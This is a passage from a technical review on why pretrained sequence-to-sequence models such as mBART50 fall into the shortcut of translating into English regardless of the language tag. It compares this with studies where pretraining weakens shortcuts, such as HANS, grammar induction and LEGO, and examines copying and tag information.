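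The third explanation is that the off-target ratio shows only which language the model writes, not how strongly it is biased toward that language. At 95.6%, the model produces about 22 wrong-language translations for every one in the right language, so the bias could weaken considerably with little effect on the ratio. If cutting the supporting examples to 0.1% divided the odds of a wrong-language translation by three in both models, the from-scratch ratio would drop from 36.8% to 16%, but the pretrained ratio would drop only from 95.6% to 88%. The pretrained model would seem to have barely improved, even though its odds fell by the same factor. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to English at the first word would help distinguish a shortcut that resists removal from one that merely started stronger.

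Partial reduction may also work better in other settings. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) varied the share of examples with English or Chinese as the target when fine-tuning a pretrained language model, and found that keeping only some of them effectively countered a decline in translation quality. But it measured quality, not wrong-language output, so the results are only loosely comparable.

### Changing the model instead of the data

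Wang and colleagues compared generalisation training with two changes to the model's design, both of which other researchers had developed on from-scratch models.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, compared four arrangements of language tags. Target-tag-only encoding, which uses a single target tag in the encoder's input, gave an off-target ratio of 12.6% on a collection of TED talks in 20 languages. The usual arrangement, with one tag in the encoder's input and one in the decoder's, gave 77.0%. On a larger dataset of parliamentary proceedings in four languages, both ratios were below 3%. Without a source tag, the encoder represented sentences from different languages more similarly, which should leave less source-language information for a shortcut to use. In one example, the model also kept attending to the target tag throughout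 the sentence, whereas its attention to the tag faded after a few words under the usual arrangement.

Each layer of a standard encoder adds its input to its output through a residual connection. This ties each position in the output to the word at the same position in the source sentence, and so preserves the source language's word order. Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, removed this connection from the attention step of one middle layer, to let the encoder form a representation that depended less on the source language. BLEU on untrained directions rose by 6.9 to 18.5 points on most of their datasets, with little change on trained directions.

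The next table gives each method's results on the English-centred data. The last two columns show the ratios as odds (wrong-language translations per correct-language one) and the factor by which each method reduced those odds.

| Method | Off-target ratio, from scratch | Off-target ratio, pretrained | Reduction in odds, from scratch | Reduction in odds, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 36.8% | 95.6% | – | – |
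| Residual connection removed | 18.5% | 92.6% | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Target-tag-only encoding | 1.8% | 38.0% | 32 times | 35 times |
| Generalisation training | 1.5% | 4.4% | 38 times | about 470 times |

In percentage terms, both design changes look much less effective after pretraining. Removing the residual connection halved the problem in the from-scratch model but barely changed it in the pretrained one. The pretrained model still scored 37.8 BLEU on the trained directions without the connection, close to its usual 38.1, so damage to the model doesn't explain the weaker effect.

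However, target-tag-only encoding reduced the odds of wrong-language output by about the same factor in both models, so the 38% that remained may only reflect how strong the shortcut was to begin with. There is no strong reason to treat odds as the correct scale, and factors calculated from ratios near 0% or 100% are imprecise. Still, the comparison shows that a fix can be just as powerful in a pretrained model and still leave far more wrong-language output.

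Adding either design change to generalisation training lowered the ratio to 0.2% for the model trained from scratch. For the pretrained model, the ratio stayed close to its level under generalisation training alone, at 4.1% with the residual connection removed and 5.2% with target-tag-only encoding.

### Which kind of resistance this is

The design changes were in place from the start of fine-tuning, so the results show how readily the shortcut forms, not whether an established one persists. They support the weakest of the three claims about removal, that the shortcut is stronger after pretraining. With the same training data and modified design, the pretrained model relied on the shortcut far more than the model without pretraining.

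The 0.1% experiment supports the claim that the shortcut survives when the examples supporting it become rare. It tests persistence because those examples were reduced after 90,000 steps of normal training. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one pretrained model, and the sampling rate is unknown. The two models also began the second phase with very different off-target ratios. The experiment does not establish that the pretrained model's preference for English weakened more slowly.

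The results point against the claim that the shortcut survives a later training stage, provided that stage contains no supporting examples. The pretrained model kept slightly more wrong-language output with English at the centre (4.4% against 1.5%), but there was no difference with Romanian and almost none with French. These results show only behavioural removal, since Wang and colleagues did not retrain the treated models on supporting examples to see how quickly the shortcut would return. The 0.1% result gives some reason to think that a few such examples might be enough to bring it back.

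## The evidence that pretraining weakens shortcuts

In the translation experiments, one example in a thousand that supported the shortcut was enough for a pretrained model to keep it almost intact. Several studies, most from 2020 to 2022, found however that pretrained models relied on shortcuts less than models trained from scratch did. In the most direct of these, a tiny share of the data also had a large effect, but those examples contradicted the shortcut.

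### Word overlap in logical inference

In 2020, Tu and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI, the standard training set, has 393,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. When a hypothesis reuses the premise's words, the premise usually entails it, so a model can score well by checking for word overlap and ignoring what the sentences mean.

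HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, exposes models that do this. One pair has the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the HANS pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

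Tu and colleagues compared several sizes of BERT, a model pretrained to fill in masked words, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text. Their model without pretraining was a BERT-base that started from random weights. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
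| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Pretraining clearly helped, and so did a larger model and more text. However, the from-scratch model was also much worse at the ordinary task, whereas Wang and colleagues' from-scratch translator nearly matched the pretrained one on the trained directions. A model that is bad at inference in general might score 50% on HANS without relying on overlap. ESIM, an older model without this kind of pretraining, reached 78.1% on MultiNLI but only 49.1% on HANS, which makes that explanation less likely.

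### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues counted 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI, about 0.18% of the data. In these pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the answer is not "entailment". They suspected that pretrained models did better on HANS because they could learn from these rare pairs.

To test this, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them, starting with the highest overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than the from-scratch model. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

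This is good causal evidence that the pretrained models needed counterexamples. It doesn't show that 727 counterexamples were enough, because the 6.4% of MultiNLI that was removed is about 25,000 pairs. Most of those pairs must have had high but incomplete overlap, and the models may have learned a good deal from them too.

The pattern of scores within HANS also fits this explanation. HANS tests three kinds of overlap, and about 85% of the 727 counterexamples belong to one of them, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. BERT-base improved most on that kind, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

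BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier researchers had reported only 53.8% on HANS for the same model, which Tu and colleagues attribute to shorter fine-tuning. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will therefore get a model that relies on the shortcut more than it would after longer training.

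### When pretraining did not help

The benefit disappeared on one task in the same paper. The models learned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing by training on 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. In this data, two questions made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases. The PAWS test set includes pairs that break this pattern, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

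Pretraining raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary question pairs from 83.0% to 90.8%, but pretrained BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS, compared with 40.6% for BERT trained from scratch. The best pretrained model, RoBERTa-base, reached only 42.6% on PAWS. The same thing happened in translation, but much more strongly.

The Quora data also had counterexamples (247), but they seem harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each test set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how difficult the intended rule is.

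Training on related tasks at the same time made the existing counterexamples more useful. When Tu and colleagues added inference data to the paraphrase training, BERT-base's score on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain depended on 228 counterexamples among the 364,000 Quora pairs. Removing them lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

They conclude from these results that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Later experiments on grammar suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

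### Preferring the right grammar rule without counterexamples

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence models on data that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question. The intended rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the shortcut is to move the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", the intended rule moves "has" and the shortcut moves "hasn't". A second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, has a similar shortcut involving nouns.

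The training set for each task had 100,000 examples. In about half, the model only had to copy the sentence, and some of these sentences were like the one about the unicorn. In the rest, it had to transform the sentence, and both rules always gave the same answer. The models had therefore seen the difficult kind of sentence but never seen it turned into a question. The next table shows how often each model moved the right word in 10,000 test sentences where the rules give different answers.

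| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| LSTM (an older type of network), from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 (multilingual T5) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART (multilingual BART) | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the from-scratch models moved the wrong word, it was nearly always the one the shortcut picks out. All four pretrained models mostly followed the intended rule. Even mBART, the least reliable of them, did far better than the from-scratch models. mBART belongs to the same family as the model in Wang and colleagues' translation experiments, so the same kind of pretraining can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another.

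The from-scratch models in the table had only one layer, so Mueller and colleagues also randomised the weights of the large models and trained them for up to 500 passes through the data. At their best, these retrained models moved the right word 25% to 50% of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the pretrained models' success. But they didn't follow the shortcut consistently either, which makes the comparison at equal size less clear-cut than the one in the table.

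During pretraining, the models more likely learned a general preference for grammatical structure from ordinary text than learned the correct rule from the missing counterexamples. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining data for statements that appeared next to the matching question. They found 13 pairs with two auxiliaries, and both rules gave the right answer for all 13. From the frequencies of such pairs and of the relevant sentence structure, which they assumed to be independent, they estimated that mT5 saw about two counterexamples in some 3.8 billion English sentences.

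Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, had already measured how such a preference grows. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each version on classification tasks that it could solve using either a grammatical feature or a superficial one. For example, the positive sentences might all have a main verb ending in "-ing" and all contain the word "the".

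With little pretraining, the models usually chose the superficial feature, even though separate tests showed that they could represent the grammatical one. The 30-billion-word model chose the grammatical feature fairly often. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical feature, and the public model needed few or none. This connects the grammar results to Tu and colleagues' inference results, because a model that already tends toward the intended rule needs less evidence to adopt it.

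*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later showed that models can learn the intended grammar rules from ambiguous data without pretraining if training continues long after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Average accuracy across runs reached 80% on datasets where earlier researchers had reported less than 20%. Models of intermediate depth did best, and the earlier models had been too shallow or too deep. Pretraining may therefore mainly help a model learn the right rule sooner and more reliably.

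The type of training may matter as well as its length. Murty and colleagues trained language models, which learn to predict each word of a text from the words before it, while Mueller and colleagues trained models to map one sentence to another. In a 2024 study, *Sometimes I am a Tree*, models learned the grammatical rule only when trained as language models.

Extensive pretraining also does not guarantee that a model will prefer the intended rule to a shortcut. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts containing examples that fitted two rules. On MultiNLI, the base model tended to follow superficial features such as word overlap, while a version further trained to follow instructions tended to judge entailment. The models were not fine-tuned on the ambiguous examples, so this test is only loosely comparable to the others.

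### Reaching the intended solution first

Pretraining can also help in ways that have little to do with language. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, gave models an artificial reasoning task. The input is a set of statements in random order, such as "c = +b; a = +1; b = −a", and the model must work out whether each variable equals 1 or −1. The intended method is to start from the known value, a, and use it to find b, then c.

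A model can find the value of the last variable in the chain without following the chain, by counting the minus signs in the whole input. The value is 1 if the count is even and −1 otherwise. The model can recognise the last variable because it appears only once. This shortcut fails when the input contains a repeated statement or a second chain.

From-scratch BERT, trained on chains of 12 variables, learned the last variable before almost all the others, as one would expect if it was counting signs. The shortcut also hurt performance. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained from-scratch models on the first five variables and the last one. These models did worse on the variables in between than models trained on the first five alone, even though they had more information.

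Pretrained BERT learned the last variable no earlier than the rest, so it had probably avoided the shortcut. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input to combine. Some linked each token to other copies of the same token, which helps a model find where else a variable appears. Others linked each token to its neighbours, which helps the model read a single statement.

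They then built these two patterns into a randomly initialised model by training two heads in each layer to match them on sequences of random tokens. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the heads' attention and the target patterns. The resulting model had never seen real text, but it too avoided the shortcut and gained much of pretraining's benefit on longer chains. Replacing the symbols "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens did not hurt pretrained BERT, so its advantage did not come from having already learned their meanings.

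Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretrained BERT avoided the shortcut because it learned quickly. By the time the model trained from scratch had learned to count signs, the pretrained one could already solve the whole chain. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The training data also favoured the intended solution. In the comparison with pretrained BERT, the models had to predict all 12 variables, and counting every minus sign works for only one of them. Even the models trained from scratch seemed to drop the shortcut eventually, since their accuracy on the last variable fell partway through training and then rose along with the others. Scores varied considerably between runs, but pretraining helped in all of them.

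### Which kinds of pretraining help

If useful attention patterns account for much of the benefit, pretraining on something other than English might help with English tasks. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) tested this on two benchmarks. In SCAN, a model translates simple commands into actions, such as "turn left twice" into two left turns. In COGS, it translates English sentences into logical formulas. Both test whether the model can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

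The table gives results for five versions of T5-base, a model with about 220 million parameters. The SCAN figures are averages over seven data splits.

| Pretraining data | SCAN | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| Mostly English web text | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| 101 languages, less than 5% English | 56.1% | 83.4% |
| Mostly computer code | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Protein sequences | 32.5% | 16.1% |

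Pretraining on code helped about as much as pretraining on English. A smaller model pretrained only to translate German into French also improved, from 59.4% to 70.6% on SCAN and from 62.7% to 83.4% on COGS. The benefit therefore probably did not come mainly from knowing English words.

Pretraining on proteins mostly hurt performance. One exception was a much larger model with three billion parameters, which scored 28.9% on SCAN after protein pretraining and 3.3% when trained from scratch. On COGS, though, the same pretraining lowered its score from 15.5% to zero. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the protein models used a different vocabulary and Orhan had to train new word representations for them during fine-tuning.

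Ordinary pretraining also lowered accuracy on some SCAN splits, which the averages don't show. On the split that tests the command "turn left" in new combinations, English pretraining lowered T5-base's accuracy from 67.6% to 55.2%. SCAN and COGS are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the other benchmarks, because a wrong answer on them doesn't show which rule the model followed. But they show that the effect of pretraining depends on what the model was pretrained to do.

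### Fitting these results to the translation experiments

The fine-tuning data explain part of the conflict. The pretrained models improved on HANS because MultiNLI contained counterexamples, and they lost the improvement when Tu and colleagues removed enough of those examples. The English-centred translation data contain no counterexamples, so being able to learn from them quickly would not help a pretrained translator.

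Having too few counterexamples is different from having some supporting examples left. Tu and colleagues kept nearly all the supporting examples and varied the counterexamples. Wang and colleagues used no counterexamples at any point in training and varied the supporting examples in the last phase.

| Fine-tuning data | Supporting examples | Counterexamples | Shortcut in the pretrained model compared with the from-scratch one |
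|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, full data | Many | Few | Weaker |
| Inference, high-overlap counterexamples removed | Many | Very few | About the same |
| Paraphrase | Many | Few, and hard to learn from | About the same or slightly stronger |
| Questions and passives | Many | None | Weaker |
| English-centred translation | Many | None | Much stronger |
| Translation, last phase with 0.1% of supporting examples | Few | None | Much stronger |
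| Translation, last phase with no supporting examples | None | None | About the same |

Pretrained models learn a lot from little data, which could explain both why a few counterexamples helped on HANS and why a few supporting examples sustained the translation shortcut. A few examples may be enough for a model to learn the intended rule or keep the shortcut, depending on which one they support. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied both kinds of example in the same model.

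It would also explain why learning fast helped on LEGO but not in translation. Wang and colleagues' pretrained translator also learned the intended behaviour early, but soon switched to the shortcut. On LEGO, training on 11 of the 12 variables continued to favour the intended method. In translation, the shortcut fitted every example as well as the intended rule did, so the training data didn't favour what the model had learned first.

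Experiments with translation models trained from scratch confirm that a few counterexamples can break this shortcut. Wu and colleagues nearly eliminated wrong-language output by fine-tuning on all 56 pairings of one sentence in eight languages. The 42 pairings without English are counterexamples. The fine-tuning worked even though the seven pairings into English, one-eighth of the training examples, still supported the shortcut.

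Their control experiments suggest that the model was learning from the content of these examples, not just from new combinations of tags. Fine-tuning on strings of digits with the same tags reduced the off-target ratio only from 51.8% to 46.1%, while fine-tuning on single words and their translations reduced it to 3.6%. In a larger model covering 30 languages, fine-tuning on a random tenth of the directions helped about as much overall as fine-tuning on all of them, so counterexamples in some directions also fixed others. But these models had no pretraining, so pretraining is not required for this sensitivity to a few examples and could at most increase it.

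There is slight evidence that counterexamples work in pretrained models too. When Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English questions and tested it on German, they saw "spontaneous translation", where a model switches to the wrong language. They then added German sentences for the model to copy, which contradict a rule of always writing English. With this change, mT5 could form German questions using what it had learned from English, although it usually also left a copy of the moved verb in its original place. Mueller and colleagues do not report how often the wrong language appeared before or after the change.

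Counterexamples cannot be the whole explanation, though. Neither the grammar tasks nor the English-centred translation data had any, yet pretraining weakened the shortcut in the grammar tasks and strengthened it in translation. The difference must come partly from what the models learned during pretraining.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, show in a simple case when the starting point matters. They consider logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on inputs that do not vary in every possible direction. The final weights are

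ŵ = w\* + P·w₀.

Here w\* depends only on the training data, w₀ is the vector of starting weights, and P keeps only the part of w₀ in directions the training inputs never cover. Pretraining therefore doesn't change the model's outputs on inputs like the training data, but it affects how the model generalizes to new kinds of input.

The untrained translation directions are new in this sense. Suppose the model's input is a list of switches, one for each possible source language and one for each possible tag. If we add some amount to the weight for an English source and subtract the same amount from the weight for every non-English tag, the two changes either cancel or do not apply in the ten trained directions. In the 20 untrained directions, only the subtraction applies. The training data cannot correct this difference, so whatever part of it is in the starting weights will remain. A real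 translator is far more complicated, but the example shows how pretraining could have a large effect on the directions that the training data leave undetermined, and that effect could be good or bad.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on images. Pretrained models were more accurate on upside-down pictures than would be expected from their accuracy on ordinary ones. When the training images had a tint that correlated with the right answer, pretraining gave almost no such benefit. They conclude that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the data, which is nearly the opposite of what Tu and colleagues concluded.

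Part of the disagreement may come from how the two papers measured the benefit of pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted only improvements beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Tu and colleagues made no such adjustment, so some of their gain on HANS may come from the models being more accurate overall. Both papers support the value of good fine-tuning data. A pretrained model fine-tuned on just 64 balanced photographs classified hair colour more robustly than one fine-tuned on the full, biased dataset.

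Recent theory describes how pretraining could push a model toward either rule. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly, in which each input feature has a single coefficient. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training picks the one with the lowest total cost. If pretraining began from very small weights, their formula implies that giving a feature a small coefficient z costs roughly

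z² / (2 · (2(1 + λ)|β| + γ²)),

where β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, λ compares the initial sizes of the network's two layers, and γ is the size of the output weights at the start of fine-tuning. The larger β is, the cheaper the feature. With λ = 0 and γ² = 0.1, for example, a feature with a pretraining coefficient of 1 costs 21 times less than one that pretraining did not use.

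Pretraining can make a feature easier to use, whether the feature serves the intended rule or a shortcut. This fits the grammar results if pretraining on ordinary text makes grammatical features easier to use, and it fits the translation results if denoising pretraining does the same for features that ignore the tag. However, Anguita and colleagues did not study shortcuts, and with other initial weights, the solution their network learns does not depend on pretraining.

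## Whether the pretraining objective taught the model to ignore the instruction

Pretraining can make some features easier for a model to use, but this does not explain which feature made the translation shortcut so much stronger in mBART50. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is copying. In denoising pretraining, the model mostly repeats its input, which it can do without using the language tag. If the model already ignores the tag when fine-tuning begins, it may easily learn a rule like "if the input is not English, write English".

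The evidence partly supports this explanation, since copying does carry over into fine-tuned translators. But mBART50 briefly followed the tag before it settled on English, and some pretraining that involved copying did no harm. What pretraining taught the model about the tag probably matters more than copying itself, although no experiment described here separates the two.

### Copying survives fine-tuning, mostly as errors

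Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* that denoising requires a model to copy about 65% of tokens, while translation requires it to copy fewer than 10%.

They trained two English-to-German translators on 4.5 million sentence pairs, one starting from the weights of the 25-language mBART and the other from random weights. Their copying ratio is the share of output words, excluding punctuation, that also appear in the source sentence. They count a copied word as an error if it is missing from the human reference translation.

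| | Human reference | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ratio after 100 steps | – | 0% | 89.4% | – |
| Final copying ratio | 8.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Errors among copied words | – | 17.4% | 27.6% | 16.8% |
| BLEU | – | 28.3 | 29.4 | 29.6 |

The pretrained model copied nearly everything at the start of fine-tuning, then lost most of the habit, while the from-scratch model had to learn to copy. By the end, the pretrained model's copying ratio was 1.5 points higher, and almost all the additional copying was mistaken. Multiplying the ratios by the error rates shows that wrongly copied words made up about 3.0% of the pretrained model's output and 1.6% of the other's, while correct copies made up nearly the same share of both (7.8% and 7.7%).

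Most of the copying involved proper nouns. In a sentence about Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi, for instance, the pretrained model left "Marshal" in English. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining, because the from-scratch model had a different architecture and was trained with larger batches.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, the copying penalty, multiplies the probability of any word that occurs in the source sentence by a constant α at each step of generation, exempting punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. They set α to 0.7. Suppose the model gives a source word a probability of 0.40 and its German translation 0.35. The penalty lowers the source word's probability to 0.28, so the model outputs the translation. A name's probability of 0.90 would fall only to 0.63, so the model would probably still copy it.

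The penalty reduced copying errors to the level of a model trained from scratch and slightly improved BLEU, but the right setting depends on the text. A translation model trained on medical documents did better on computing documents with α at 1.2, which encourages copying, because computing texts contain many terms that should be copied unchanged.

This remedy would do little to fix the translation shortcut. When a model translates French into English instead of Chinese, most of the unwanted words do not occur in the French source, so the penalty does not apply to them. The penalty also does not change the model's weights, so the tendency to copy remains.

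Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation*, investigated which part of the model is responsible for this tendency to copy. They trained English–German translation models that started from mBART's encoder alone, from both its encoder and its decoder, or from neither. When the search kept five candidate translations, all three models copied about 13% of words. When it kept 100, the model with the pretrained decoder copied 19.4%, while the one with only the pretrained encoder copied 12.9%. The pretrained decoder therefore seems to assign high probability to copied sentences, even though an ordinary search rarely selects them.

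Pretraining the decoder also made the model's output depend less on the input. When the researchers inserted one extra token at the start of the source, 7.8% of this model's translations became almost entirely different, compared with 0.5% for the other two models. A decoder that attends less to its input could plausibly keep writing in whatever language it started in, which is an alternative to the copying explanation.

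Copying can also be worse in untrained directions than Liu and colleagues' English–German test could reveal. In *Subword Segmentation and a Single Bridge Language Affect Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2020) studied models trained from scratch on English paired with French, Czech, German and Finnish. In the training data, 9.7% of subwords (words or pieces of words) were the same in source and target, compared with 24.8% in the models' output for untrained directions.

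Rios and colleagues then split words into pieces separately for each language, so that the languages shared fewer pieces. The overlap in training fell only to 8.0%, but the overlap in untrained directions fell to 7.0%, and average BLEU there rose from 15.4 to 20.5. A modest amount of copying in training can therefore lead to much more copying in directions without training data. This makes Wang and colleagues' idea more plausible, although leaving source words untranslated is a different failure from writing in English.

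### From copying to English

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a model that copies French can quickly switch to the shortcut of always translating French into English, because both habits ignore the tag on French input. They argue that this transition may also explain the breakdown near step 600.

Their averages over the untrained directions fit a change of this kind. At first, the pretrained model's wrong-language output was mainly in the source language. Source-language output fell to zero by step 600, and after that nearly all the wrong-language output was in English. The from-scratch model never went through a copying stage.

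Comparing the sample translations of the northern-lights sentence under two different tags shows what happened in between:

| Fine-tuning step | Output with the English tag | Output with the Chinese tag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The French sentence, copied | The French sentence, copied |
| 200 | A mixture of French and English | French, with "admire" changed to "see" |
| 300 to 500 | English | Chinese |
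| 600 | Breakdown | The English tag, repeated |
| 700 onwards | English | English |

The Chinese output was in the right language and mostly had the right meaning, although it replaced the northern lights with a sunset. The English output at these steps had similar problems, including the phrase "boring auroras".

From step 300 to step 500, changing the tag changed the output language. This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the model ignores the tag throughout. During those steps, the model had stopped copying and was following the instruction in a direction it had never trained on. It then lost that ability, so it did not pass directly from one habit of ignoring the tag to the other.

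A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true. Fine-tuning might have suppressed the old behaviour without removing it, leaving the model able to return to it easily. The breakdown might also have damaged the model's use of the tag, and the model might then have relearned the simplest rule that fitted the data. An unstable update is still possible, even though the learning rate had reached only about 6% of its maximum at step 600.

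Copying may also have played no part. By step 300 the pretrained model could translate French into English fairly well, which took the from-scratch model thousands of steps. If the shortcut tends to form once a model can translate, pretraining would make it appear earlier just by speeding up learning. That would explain the timing but not why the two models ended with such different off-target ratios.

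Wang and colleagues show this sequence for only one sentence, and they systematically tested the effect of changing the tag only on finished models. Repeating that test about every 50 steps during the first thousand, over several runs, would show how widely the model followed the tag and whether it always stopped doing so before the shortcut appeared. This would take little compute, because each run would need only the first 1% of the original fine-tuning.

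### How much the tag adds to the source

The reason a model can afford to ignore the tag is easiest to see as a calculation. Take the six-language data with English at the centre and equal sampling of the ten directions, where the source language i and the output language z share 1 bit of information. The extra information that the tag j provides once the source language is known is

I(j; z | i) = H(z | i) − H(z | i, j),

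where H measures uncertainty in bits. In training the output is always in the tagged language, so the last term is zero and the tag adds whatever uncertainty the source leaves:

- **English source:** five output languages are equally likely, so the tag adds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.
- **Any other source:** the output is always English, so the tag adds log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

In denoising pretraining, by contrast, the output is always in the same language as the input, so a model that can recognise the input language doesn't need the tag for any language, except perhaps when the damaged text is too short for its language to be identified. This makes the claim that mBART50 learned to ignore the tag more precise. It also explains why the model wrote French under every tag when Wang and colleagues tested it before fine-tuning.

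If a dataset has two centre languages, English and German, and pairs French equally often with each, a French source has two equally likely output languages, and the tag adds −2 × ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit of information. Wang and colleagues trained models on three datasets of this kind.

| Centre languages | Off-target ratio, from scratch | Off-target ratio, pretrained | BLEU on untrained directions, from scratch → pretrained |
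|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 0.1% | 0.1% | 29.3 → 29.7 |
| English and Chinese | 0.2% | 0.4% | 29.0 → 29.1 |
| German and Chinese | 0.2% | 0.1% | 33.2 → 33.5 |

In the control, where the fine-tuning data required the tag, the off-target ratio never exceeded 0.4%, with or without pretraining, and pretraining slightly improved the translations. Fine-tuning therefore overrode anything mBART50 had learned about ignoring the tag. Pretraining seems to have affected whether the model followed the tag only when the fine-tuning data did not require it. Wang and colleagues report only the final results, so the control cannot show whether a learned tendency to ignore the tag slowed the model's learning early in fine-tuning.

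The control also shows that the total information shared by source and output is an unreliable guide to the shortcut. Assuming equal amounts of text in each direction, that total is exactly 1 bit with one centre language. With two centres, it is still 1 bit if the data exclude pairs between them, and about 0.7 bits if the data include those pairs. So the total may hardly have changed while the shortcut almost disappeared. The information that the tag adds for non-centre sources rose from 0 bits to 1, which fits the result much better.

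The tag can also help when it adds less than one bit of information about the target language. Rios and colleagues added 350,000 sentence pairs each for German–Czech and French–Finnish to data with about five million English pairs per language. If training sampled in proportion to these amounts, the tag would add only about 0.35 bits for a non-English source. In the six directions that remained untrained, average BLEU rose from 20.9 to 24.0, and the share of output in English fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. Even the original 1.7% was low, although the tag had then added no information for non-English sources, so data of this kind allow a model to take the shortcut of ignoring the tag but do not force it to.

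### Pretraining that requires the tag

If mBART50's problem is that it never needed the tag, pretraining that makes the tag necessary should have the opposite effect. The decoder pretraining that Gu and colleagues tried in 2019 is a test of this. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, and training maximised

log P(y | **0**, j),

where y is the target sentence and **0** is the blank source. The model could learn which language to write only from the tag and from the words it had already written. After 20,000 steps, Gu and colleagues restored the source and trained the whole model to translate.

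In their explanation, a translation's language should come from the tag and its meaning from the source sentence. Decoder pretraining teaches the model to link the tag to the output language first, so the model has less need to learn a link between the source and output languages.

Gu and colleagues compared this method with back-translation, in which a translation model generates artificial sentence pairs for the missing directions. These pairs are counterexamples to the shortcut. The table shows average BLEU on the untrained directions. The models in the last column trained on real sentence pairs in every direction, so their scores are a rough upper limit.

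| Dataset | Standard training | Decoder pretraining | Back-translation | Real data for every direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 4 languages | 29.4 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.4 |
| Recorded talks, 5 languages | 17.0 | 22.3 | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| United Nations, 4 languages | 15.0 | 30.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 |

Decoder pretraining closed more than half of the gap to full training on every dataset, without additional text. Scores on the trained directions changed by only −0.1 to +1.3 BLEU, so the gain did not come mainly from better translation in general. Back-translation did better still, but it requires generating data for every missing direction, which takes more computation as the number of languages grows.

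These results also suggest that a strong pretrained decoder is not harmful in itself. Much like mBART's decoder, Gu and colleagues' could write fluently before it had seen any source sentences, but theirs had learned to choose the language from the tag.

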